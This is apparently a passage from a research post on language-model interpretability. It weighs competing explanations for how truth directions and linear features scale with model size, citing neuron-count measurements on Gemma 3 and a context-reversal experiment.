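| Text statistics | More general directions, as models learn variables that separate facts share |
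| Deflationary explanation | Better separation of the original examples, but not of new ones |

The results for grammaticality are evidence against a purely deflationary explanation. Directions in larger models worked on many more datasets, even when Li and Kim used shuffled labels as a control. Either training dynamics or text statistics could explain this trend, and the comparison can't separate them because the larger models were usually deeper, wider and trained on more text.

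The evidence on superposition is mixed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of standard models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. If the number of features present at once grows in the same way, larger models may have no less interference than smaller ones, because the dimensions needed to read features linearly grow with the square of that number. But neurons aren't features, and part of the rise comes from the larger models having more layers.

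Training dynamics might explain why truth directions reversed more strongly in larger Gemma 3 models. On "opposite day", the expected next word reverses along with the meaning of a correct answer, so the targets contain a strong interaction between truth and context. A deeper network should fit its targets more closely, so its truth direction would reverse more. Alternatively, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, the 4B model may just be worse at following a long conversation. Comparing models of equal width but different depth, trained on the same text, would help distinguish these explanations.
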